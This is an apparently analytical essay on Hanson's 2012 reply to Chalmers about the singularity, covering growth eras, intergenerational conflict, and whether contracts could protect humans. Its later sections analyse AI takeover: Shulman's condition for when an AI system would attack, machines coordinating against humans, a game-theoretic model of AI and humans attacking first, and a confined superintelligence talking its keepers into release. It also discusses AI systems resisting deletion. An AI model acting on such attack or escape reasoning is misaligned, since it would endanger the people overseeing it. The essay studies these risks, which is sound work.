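# Robin Hanson's "Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict"

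## Chalmers's paper on the singularity and the symposium about it

Robin Hanson's "Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict", published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012, responds to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on the prospect of machines far more intelligent than humans. Hanson argues that extrapolating past growth is enough to predict such machines, and that the conflicts Chalmers feared between humans and machines are the ones older generations have always had with younger ones. He argues that enforcing contracts would ease those conflicts better than trying to prove that AI systems have benign values.

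According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, Hanson is an associate professor of economics there and wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), about a world run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a software copy of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson also studies economic growth over the very long run, and his *Economics of the Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, treats the arrivals of farming and of industry as singularities.

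### The outside view and the inside view

Hanson and Chalmers use different kinds of evidence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely next steps. The outside view sets those details aside and looks at how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out.

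Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, illustrates this with a textbook he worked on. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared. Fox answered that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. Fox knew this history, yet his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

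Kahneman calls that forecast's accuracy a fluke and recommends the outside view only when the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. There is no agreed reference class for a singularity. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a game of "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped belief in the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), had grouped the singularity itself with the great jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and so reached a very different forecast.

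People have also come to use the term "outside view" more loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo writes that it originally meant using statistics from a class of closely similar cases. He complains that people now also apply it to trend extrapolation and loose analogy, which gives those methods a good reputation they have not earned. Hanson does not use the term in the 2012 paper, but he takes the outside view in this looser sense, because he extrapolates a growth trend and draws an analogy between conflicts rather than tallying similar cases as Fox does.

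### The argument for superintelligence

Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Chalmers calls the rapid rise in intelligence that would result an intelligence explosion, or singularity.

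He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human lies beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises, each with the proviso that no "defeater" gets in the way:

1. Humans will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
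3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine whose parts obey laws, that humans will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely, and that a simulation that reproduced the brain's behaviour would count as AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone and postpones the question of consciousness. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and that intelligent observers would find themselves on a lucky planet however rare such planets are. Chalmers then gave the evolutionary argument less weight and emulation the main role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to his commentators.

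The second premise depends on how AI is first created. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after it first works, and Chalmers calls such methods extendible. Emulation on its own is not extendible, since copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. But researchers could find an extendible method sooner by running emulations at high speed or in large numbers.

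The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and in particular on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point and no explosion occurs. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns the most serious structural objection to his view. He answers that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences between designs. Alan Turing's abilities, for example, were not so far above the average person's, and the result was the computer. This single example from within the human range is suggestive at best, and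 Chalmers does not claim that his argument is conclusive. In his reply, he regretted that none of his commentators had concentrated on the thesis, which he thought might largely determine the prospects for a singularity.

Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence", because someone might deny that it names any single, measurable thing. Suppose some capacity, such as programming ability, helps its possessor create systems with still more of that capacity. That capacity will then grow explosively, and so will other capacities to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers acknowledges a weakness in this version. People care about the ability to do science, wage war, make peace or be happy, and how closely any of these tracks programming ability is an open question.

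Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, spans he chose to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought software was the bottleneck. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His caution now looks extreme. In July 2026 the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* rebutted the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the singularity was already under way. That November, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and Kokotajlo put it above 50.

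Defeaters are things that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers defines them this narrowly because, if a defeater were anything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly a tautology. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People may not want to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or AI+ systems may see no advantage in creating successors. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, though he doubts that prohibition could last indefinitely. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop the research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

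### Why values decide the outcome

Chalmers thinks that if nothing stops the process, what happens afterwards depends largely on what the most capable systems value. His reason is that superintelligent systems could bring about most of what they aimed at, and nothing would protect the things they were indifferent to. He uses "values" to mean goals, desires and preferences of every kind, and grants that ascribing them to machines may be a sort of anthropomorphism.

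Machines could therefore cause disaster without being hostile to humans. Chalmers imagines a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and concludes that humans could not expect to survive in the long run. He does not explain at that point how this would happen, though he later names space and energy as things humans and machines might compete for. He says the chances of human survival would be unclear even if the system valued human lives, if it did so only as part of valuing all conscious or intelligent life.

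How hard it is to get a system's values right depends on how the system is created. Emulated or enhanced humans would start with human values, whose flaws people at least understand. Programmers who write a system directly might be able to specify its goals. With machine learning, they can only reward some kinds of behaviour and hope that the right dispositions form. Artificial evolution is worse, because systems that have evolved to reproduce themselves have no particular reason to defer to another species. Good values could also be lost in any later generation, since each generation designs the next. For instance, an emergency might leave a system no time to get its successor's values right.

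Yudkowsky and others had proposed building AI systems whose designers can prove that the systems, and every system they create, will always have certain benign values. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect that anyone would reach AI or AI++ first under such a constraint, but he called the approach "a sort of ideal that we might aim for". Without such a proof, he would give the first AI+ systems the best values available and let them work out how to pass those values on. He would also slow the process down, for example by building early systems that strongly disvalue creating successors. He thought confinement would only help temporarily, since a superintelligence that could communicate with its keepers would know how to talk them into releasing it. A footnote gives Hanson's contrary opinion that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values.

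All this assumes that a highly intelligent system can have any values, a view Chalmers associates with David Hume. On Immanuel Kant's view, a fully rational being is also moral, so an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. Humans would then have less control over the values of later systems, but might also need less. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain, and the case for his alarm about neutral systems is no stronger than the case for Hume's view.

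### Four places for humans

Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans and machines would interact little or not at all, perhaps because one side lived in a virtual world. Chalmers compares this to a society that ignores progress elsewhere. In inferiority, humans would share a world with the machines as lesser beings. He doubts that this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than human brains. He also thinks it would diminish the significance of human lives, even if the machines cared above all about human happiness.

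That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. Chalmers prefers it because humans would then be the machines' peers. To keep up with the machines in the long run, humans would probably have to give up their biological brains, by replacing them part by part or by "uploading", which means scanning a brain and running the result on a computer.

His preference therefore depends on whether a person survives uploading. Chalmers argues that an upload would be conscious. If surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one at a time with exact functional equivalents, he finds it hard to believe that experience would vanish at some particular neuron, or fade while the patient kept insisting that nothing had changed. But he has no settled view on whether the upload would be the same person. The one option he finds attractive might therefore amount to extinction, with uploads succeeding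 the original people.

### The symposium

Chalmers lectured on the singularity at the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness. Uziel Awret, the guest editor, recalls in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers talked at a party at the end of the conference and agreed that the subject suited a special issue. Awret sought commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers and others, and received enough for two issues. Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists Hanson's paper in the first, on pages 119 to 125.

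There were 26 commentaries in all, by 28 authors. Nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. Most of the remaining fields, among them physics, psychiatry and neuroscience, had one representative each, and Hanson was the only economist. In his reply Chalmers sorted the commentaries by their attitude to the singularity. About four endorsed it wholeheartedly, including Kurzweil's. Eleven or so were sympathetic, about seven were thoroughly sceptical, and three struck him as mildly sceptical: those of the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz, and Hanson's. (He left one, by the philosopher Richard Brown, out of this count; it deals mainly with consciousness.)

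He also sorted them by subject. Nearly half were about whether there would be a singularity, or AI, at all. Only three, including Hanson's, were mainly about how to manage a singularity. In one of the other two, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would hold back further AI development until people understood it better. In the other, the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI system so that it could not escape.

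"Mildly sceptical" is an odd label for Hanson, who, as Awret observes, accepted all three of Chalmers's premises. Prinz suspected that some catastrophe would come before superintelligence, and Dennett doubted that humans could devise a fair measure of intelligence. Hanson expected superintelligence within a few centuries, much as Chalmers did, and complained that anyone who had looked at the history of growth should have expected it already.

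## Hanson's case that neither the growth nor the conflict is new

In his 2012 paper, Hanson starts by observing that people have collectively become better at almost every task over human history, including many mental tasks such as calculating, inferring and summarising. He calls a person, a machine or a nation intelligent when it is good at a wide range of mental tasks. By that standard, civilisation has been growing more intelligent all along.

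### From foraging to industry

The rate of growth has risen too, in steps. Foragers took about a million years to grow from ten thousand people to ten million, doubling roughly every 100,000 years. In the farming era, which Hanson dates from about 5,000 to 300 years ago, the population and the economic capacity that supported it doubled about every 1,000 years. Over the last century of industry, the world economy doubled about every 15 years.

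The economy therefore grew 100 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 67 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new era brought another jump of that size, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between about 1.8 and 2.7 months. Output would then grow between 20-fold and 100-fold every year.

Hanson dates the next jump by counting doublings instead of years. He writes that industry seems to have been through more doublings already than foraging or farming. If eras last for a similar number of doublings, and if a new one is coming at all, it should start within a century or so. By his figures, foragers had about ten doublings, farmers about five, and industry about seven in its last century, so industry passes foraging only if its slower early growth is included. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum, he had counted nine, seven and ten, which made the next jump look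 overdue. A comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, gave a date of about 2075.

For individual intelligence, Hanson cites the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores in rich countries of about three points a decade for roughly a century. Chalmers's standard for superintelligence is to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Hanson says that civilisation already exceeds its ancestors of 100,000 years ago by that much on many mental tasks. He thinks civilisation's total capacity is what matters for the benefits Chalmers hopes for, such as cures for all diseases. If Chalmers means individuals, Hanson argues that centuries of gains like the Flynn effect could meet the standard, provided growth speeds up again.

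### Whether two jumps can support a third

Hanson had been working on these jumps since the 1990s. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody has direct measurements for most of that time, so the economist Brad DeLong had inferred output from population, relying on the fact that most people lived near subsistence.

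Hanson tried two ways of joining the eras. One adds exponential curves together, as if the old and new economies grew side by side without affecting each other. The other has an extra parameter for each transition, which sets how sudden or gradual the transition is. The two fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. A model in which growth accelerates continuously fit much worse, with an error of 10 per cent, and implied that economic output would become infinite in 2004.

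The two good fits lead to very different forecasts. Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble one of the earlier ones, and used those jumps to estimate a range for the next doubling time.

| Version | Foragers | Farmers | Industry | Next era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998, added curves | 230,000 years | 860 years | 15 years, after a 58-year phase | about three weeks to four years |
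| Hanson, 1998, adjustable transitions | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | 250,000 years | 900 years | 15 years | a week to a month |
| The 2012 paper | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 15 years | two to three months |

Hanson preferred the second model and called its estimate "remarkably precise". But the two curves fit almost equally well, and choosing between them moves the answer from weeks to as much as four years. The range in IEEE Spectrum, a week to a month, doesn't follow from the figures beside it, which put the past jumps at 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing fifteen years by those numbers gives three months and three weeks. Starting instead from the 6.3 years of the 1998 model gives roughly a week to a month.

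The forager figures are the least certain. Hanson had two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, and the genetic research behind them concluded only that steady exponential growth could not be ruled out. Between 2008 and 2012, his estimate of the forager doubling time fell from 250,000 years to 100,000, which by itself cut the first jump in growth rate from about 250-fold to 100-fold.

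The number of cases is also small, and it depends on what counts as one. Hanson's 2008 post, as quoted in Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, lists "perhaps four" singularities: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. But the doubling in the era of animal brains was in the size of the largest brains, which Hanson noted isn't directly comparable with output. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complained that hardly anyone in this debate, Hanson included, had systematically tested how well such models fit. Two measured jumps are enough to show that the growth rate of the world economy isn't fixed, but not how often jumps come, how large they are, or whether there will be a third. Hanson's 2012 claim is conditional on another jump happening at all: *if* a new era is coming, it should come within a century or so.

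Hanson has reasons for his forecast besides the growth curve, as he protested in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. In IEEE Spectrum he argued that no improvement to a single sector could cause a jump in growth, because each sector is a small part of the economy. Changes to human labour could have a larger effect, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most human mental work would speed up growth because factories can turn out machines much faster than parents and schools can turn out workers. The cost of such a workforce would also fall as fast as the cost of computing. This inside-view argument is fairly persuasive, but it is missing from the 2012 paper, where he bases the forecast on the pattern of past growth alone.

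### Chalmers's objection about timing

Chalmers replied that his conclusion included a timescale, which Hanson had ignored. A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. He granted that economic and cultural development is more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it took 100,000 years to put civilisation as far ahead of its ancestors as they were ahead of mice. Chalmers said Hanson gave "no argument for this enormous speed-up", which would be needed to fit the same change into a few centuries.

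That is unfair to the paper, because its argument depends on the growth eras. Much of the speed-up has already happened. By Hanson's figures, the economy has doubled about thirteen times in the last 100,000 years, about once under foraging, five times under farming and seven times in the last century of industry, plus a few more times during industry's slower start. At 15 years each, another thirteen doublings would take about two centuries even without a new era. In a new era, all thirteen would take two to three years.

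In the foraging and farming eras, those doublings came mostly from growth in the number of people, and a larger population of subsistence farmers is not obviously a more intelligent one. Hanson asserts the comparison with mice for "many mental tasks" but offers no way to measure it.

Chalmers has a stronger case about individuals. Researchers have observed the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ of three points a decade, only within the industrial era. Nothing in the record shows that IQ gains speed up when the economy does, and Hanson gives no other reason to think so. If they did speed up as much as the economy did in the earlier jumps, three points a decade would become 200 to 300, and superintelligent individuals would follow quickly, so far as IQ means anything at such levels.

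Calling this future a "simple continuation" of historical trends is also odd, because two different patterns could continue. One is steady growth within the present era, which is a continuation in the ordinary sense. The other is the series of sudden jumps that Hanson calls "singularities", a word he had defined in IEEE Spectrum as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". When he needs growth to speed up again, he is relying on the second pattern, and to that extent he is describing a new singularity as the continuation of a trend.

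Hanson's jump differs somewhat from Chalmers's singularity because it needs only large numbers of machines about as capable as people. Hanson also doubted that a small group could race ahead by improving its own tools. In a 2008 post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the computer mouse its first public demonstration in 1968 and also showed hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

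### Growth in 2026

The world economy is currently growing more slowly than in Hanson's industrial era. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* that the International Monetary Fund's October forecast is for real growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027. At those rates output doubles every 23 and 21 years. The industrial era's 15-year doubling time would require growth of 4.7 per cent.

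This counts against the model Hanson preferred in 1998. In that model, the 15-year doubling time was a stage in a slow transition towards 6.3 years, with the new economy overtaking the old in 2020. Growth should by then have been midway between the two rates, with a doubling time of about twelve and a half years and falling.

Meanwhile AI has advanced very quickly. Even a 2025 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, as the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones noted in slides for a May 2026 talk. In an article in the Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones asks why such progress barely shows in the growth figures. He writes in the abstract of the working-paper version, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but that "weak links",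 the tasks machines still can't do, will probably slow the acceleration.

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, explains why Jones expects little change in the medium term. Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, so even free and unlimited software would raise output only modestly. In one illustrative calculation, replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19 per cent, and a change that large would take decades.

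Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the mathematics. They combine the outputs of different tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output by the formula

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ less than 1.

Here σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is one half and two tasks each produce 2 units, total output is 1. If the first task's output becomes infinite, the total rises only to 2, the amount the second task produces. Their simulated growth rate reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. Growth explodes if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, but not until around 2060.

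Some readers think this is much too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent by 2040 but expects at least 30 per cent, predicting that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Jones calls his own perspective "inherently speculative" (quoted in Kling 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*). At 30 per cent a year, the economy would still take about two years and eight months to double, more than ten times as long as in Hanson's extrapolation.

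Jones's weak links are less of a problem for Hanson than they may seem. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson also described most tasks as complements, so machines speed up growth dramatically only once they can take over a very wide range of human work. He thought that ordinary innovations, including computers, don't change an era's growth rate, and that past jumps took much less time than the old economy took to double. In his view, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of an industrial-style transition becoming noticeable. If he is right, we would expect to see 3.1 per cent growth shortly before a jump, but also if no jump were coming.

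The figures count more heavily against his use of economic growth as a measure of intelligence. Machines have improved enormously on mental tasks while the world economy has grown at its usual pace, so someone who tracked only output would have missed the improvement. Chalmers's method of looking at the machines themselves has been more informative for judging when they will overtake people.

### The two conflicts between generations

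The other half of the 2012 paper covers what happens when more capable beings arrive. Hanson calls things "descendants" if they originate from us and inherit their form and details from us, which makes future machines a younger generation. He then describes two conflicts that generations have always had.

The first conflict is over resources and arises when generations are alive at the same time. Children start out at the mercy of adults, but the positions later reverse because people's abilities decline with age and newer generations tend to be more capable anyway. The young may then defer to the old less than the old would like. Natural selection gave humans enough sympathy for vulnerable relatives to keep the species going, but in severe shortages people have still killed infants, the elderly and those outside their family. Hanson writes that "in the extreme, new generations might exterminate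 old ones", so humans might not survive a conflict even if it is of a familiar kind.

The second conflict is over values. Older generations want younger ones to remember them and to stay loyal to their religion, nation, customs or moral norms. The young drift away, partly by chance and partly because circumstances change. Hanson thinks most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike much of how loyalties have changed since. While both generations are alive, they can bargain over values much as they do over resources. After the older generation dies, its influence depends on what it taught the young, which can fade quickly.

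Hanson assigns each of Chalmers's worries to one of these conflicts. The conflict over resources includes Chalmers's fear of competing with machines for valuable things, his doubt that systems evolved to reproduce would defer to humans, and his four possible places for humans. In Hanson's rather mocking version, isolation is a retirement community, and inferiority means living among more capable young people. Integration, Chalmers's preferred option, becomes an older generation's wish to always be the most capable one around. The conflict over values includes Chalmers's hope that AI systems will value human survival, obedience to humans, peace and justice, as well as his warning about merely neutral systems.

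The comparison fits the kind of conflict well but is little help in judging its scale, and Hanson concedes that the future could differ from the past in ways worth studying. Longer lives or faster growth could mean more generations alive at once, with wider gaps in ability between them. Copying minds directly, instead of raising new ones from infancy, might keep the values of new generations closer to those of the old. (He plainly means ems, though the paper never uses the word.) And if designers could write values into a mind explicitly and transparently, indoctrination might become easier and more reliable.

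The last two would soften the conflict over values, but the first would sharpen the conflict over resources, and it is very large under Hanson's own forecast. At today's growth rate, the world economy doubles a little less than once during a 20-year retirement. If it doubled every two or three months, it would double about 90 times or more, provided the new era lasted that long. But Hanson's rule is that eras run for a similar number of doublings, so the new era would end in about two years, and a person who retired just before it began could expect to outlive it.

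## Whether contracts and law could protect humans from stronger AI

Hanson proposed in 2012 that courts enforce two kinds of contract, one for the conflict over resources and one for the conflict over values. Under a retirement contract, people save while they are productive and receive support once they are not. Under a bequest contract, an older generation pays a younger one to keep certain loyalties after the older one dies. If humans are about to become the less capable generation, they would save now, live on their property later, and pay their machine descendants to keep honouring what humans care about.

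Retirement contracts already work fairly well. Hanson notes that people in rich countries usually keep such promises even to strangers, although crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation sometimes reduce the savings. Bequest contracts have far fewer precedents. In principle the dead could pay well, since money left at 4 per cent interest grows about fiftyfold in a century. But Hanson admits that the law enforces few such terms, because people dislike letting the dead control the living. He still recommends both kinds of contract because, he says, history offers many successful precedents. That is true of retirement contracts, but people would have to start enforcing bequest terms more widely before AI systems could continue the practice.

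### Why the stronger party would keep its promises

A weak party can rely on a contract only if the strong party has a reason to keep it. Hanson argues that it does, because breaking one contract could undermine others. If the same courts and rules enforce nearly all contracts, a generation that cheats its retirees casts doubt on every other agreement, including those it depends on. So he wants enforcement to be simple, consistent and broad, and to become a deep habit before the balance of power shifts.

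Hanson had made an earlier version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, where he compared deciding what robots to have with deciding which country to live in. He said that people forced to emigrate would look for work, cheap goods and safety from crime, and would give little thought to the inhabitants' values. Once robots are far more capable than people, he argued, humans will be like retirees choosing a country, and will need little from their neighbours beyond respect for property. In such a rich world, even a modest income should buy a comfortable life.

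Readers kept asking why the robots wouldn't exterminate everyone. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009) that any large majority could already kill or enslave a small group, such as today's retirees, and take what it owns. But he argued that organising this takes a lot of resources, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would also make it easier to repeat, giving everyone in the majority more reason to fear being next. Victims who lived among everyone else would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest another target. Hanson quoted his 1994 essay on brain emulations, in which short people plot to kill tall ones and then wonder whether blond people will be next. He also warned there that it might be especially unwise to treat emulations as property, because slaves and other segregated classes are the ones who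 rebel.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a response to Chalmers's first paper, Hanson listed three reasons people fear foreigners: an instinctive fear of strangers, the prospect of richer people outbidding them, and war or theft. He thought differences in values mattered mainly to the first, and that trade, contracts and treaties had made that instinct a poor reason for fear. Similar values can even make the second problem worse, since someone who wants a sea view is better off if the rich prefer mountains. When readers took him to mean that robots' values made no difference, he added that humans and robots should live intermingled, so that many alliances of interest include both, and should use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within and between the two groups.

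Hanson left these two conditions out of the 2012 paper, though he quoted them in *Chalmers Reply #2*, the post announcing the paper. The unravelling argument depends on them. If AI systems had one body of law for themselves and another for dealing with humans, they could scrap the second without endangering the first.

### Chalmers's objections and Grace's answer

Chalmers had pointed to this weakness in a 2010 footnote. He argued that AI systems much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. Their own laws, he added, might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. Hanson conceded in 2012 that his approach would not work in every scenario, but still thought it easier and safer than trying to prove that no descendant would ever have bad values.

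In his 2012 reply, Chalmers made two objections based on the difference in power. Humans may have too little to offer AI systems to outweigh what the systems could gain by other means, and the systems may have little reason to respect human law. He thought both points depended heavily on the systems' values, so even someone who relies on contracts would have to make sure those values fell within an appropriate range.

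The objection about payment depends largely on the one about incentives. Humans who had saved would own land, shares and other assets, and they could pay for a great deal as long as AI systems respected their ownership. Otherwise, they would have only their labour to sell. So the main question is why a stronger party would respect property, and Chalmers doesn't discuss Hanson's reason, the fear of unravelling.

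The researcher Katja Grace had doubted that law could restrain much more powerful machines, but partly changed her mind. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in a smaller conflict. Plotters have to win over a majority before anyone reports them, and many of the people they approach must expect a fair chance of being among the next victims. Neither obstacle is specific to humans. But people also have empathy, which machines might lack, so the safety of the elderly is poor evidence of what law can do alone. Grace thought the treatment of criminals and hated minorities was a better test. She guessed that law usually leaves them much better off, though she hadn't looked into it extensively.

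Grace thought human safety depends less on how weak humans are than on how power is spread among the strong. A system more powerful than everyone else combined could ignore the law, but many powerful systems might hold one another to it. That protection could fail if the line between humans and machines is the clearest one in society. Each machine could then expect the others to join an attack on humans and expect the attacks to stop there, so none would have much reason to fear being next. Grace therefore thought humans would be safer among a wide variety of robots and human-machine mixtures. Her argument is a serious problem for Hanson, because humans and AI systems differ far more obviously than tall and short people do.

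In another post, Grace preferred law for a different reason, that outsiders can check whether someone has followed a rule. Inspectors can find out whether a company gave its workers toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks was the best by human values. The same would be true of AI systems cleverer than their inspectors. She granted that a machine that wanted what humans want would be far better than one that merely traded with them. She also thought values would matter most if the first AI were so powerful that nobody but its programmer had any say.

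### When an attack would pay

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, describes the choice in a way that makes the disagreement easier to see. Whether an AI system attacks depends on how the value it expects from cooperating compares with what it expects from a successful attack and from a failed one. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *V* the value of everything it would then control, and *L* what it would lose by having broken the law. Let *C* be the value of cooperating, including the wealth the system already has. If a failed attack leaves it with nothing, attacking pays when

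*p* × (*V* − *L*) > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that victory is worth *V* = 100 and cooperation is worth *C* = 60. If breaking the law does not reduce the value of victory, attacking is better than cooperating when the chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent. If breaking the law reduces that value by 30, to 70, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent. If it reduces the value by 45, to 55, cooperating is better even if the system is certain to win.

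Chalmers's objection about payment is that *C* may be low, and his objection about incentives is that *L* may be close to zero. The systems' power also pushes *p* towards 100 per cent. Hanson's argument is mainly about *L*. If victory is certain, the law protects humans only when *L* exceeds what the system would gain by attacking, *V* − *C*, which is 40 in this example. That gain could be small if humans owned little. If they held 1 per cent of the world's wealth and the system already controlled the rest, it would gain only 1, and even a slight risk of unravelling would deter it. Poor retirees might therefore be safer than rich ones. But *L* could also shrink if everyone regarded robbing a tiny, useless group as a special case.

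Shulman suggested that if reliably safe systems prove infeasible, people could build ones whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and credibly promise to make cooperation nearly as attractive as victory. Shulman also argued that, with few exceptions, systems with very different goals would be averse to risking their resources, and so would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless they were very likely to win. For example, if a system valued resources by their square root, the threshold of 60 per cent would rise to 77 per cent. Risk aversion helps only while the outcome of a conflict is uncertain, so it would not deter a system that was sure of winning.

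Humans would also need the law to protect their property throughout their retirement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of expropriation is 1 per cent a year. Humans would then have a 95 per cent chance of still owning their property after five years. If the risk is instead 1 per cent for each doubling of the economy, because each doubling brings new kinds of AI system and a new balance of power, the chance falls faster. With four doublings a year, roughly the pace Hanson expects in a new growth era, it would be 82 per cent after five years and 45 per cent after 20. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, it would still be 82 per cent after 20 years. Fast growth would also make savings grow faster, but only for humans who still had them.

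### Contract rights for AI systems

The idea has recently returned as a proposal to give AI systems legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein note that the law treats an AI system as property, which its owner may delete or retrain at will. They argue that if a capable system has goals its owner doesn't share, each side has reason to attack first. They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it.

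| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if its opponent attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Legal penalties for the AI system don't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

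A right against deletion would help only in some cases. The AI system will attack unless it gets more than 1,000 for obeying, and humans would do better to leave it alone unless they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since honouring it reduces their payoff. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

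Salib and Goldstein propose instead letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. A system might, for instance, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

That calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in saying that discounting the future would, in general, simply mean that more trades were needed. If a system values each trade at a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A system could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace if trades were daily, but by only about 0.7 per cent if they were monthly. Even without discounting,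 a side that expects an attack does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights could help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

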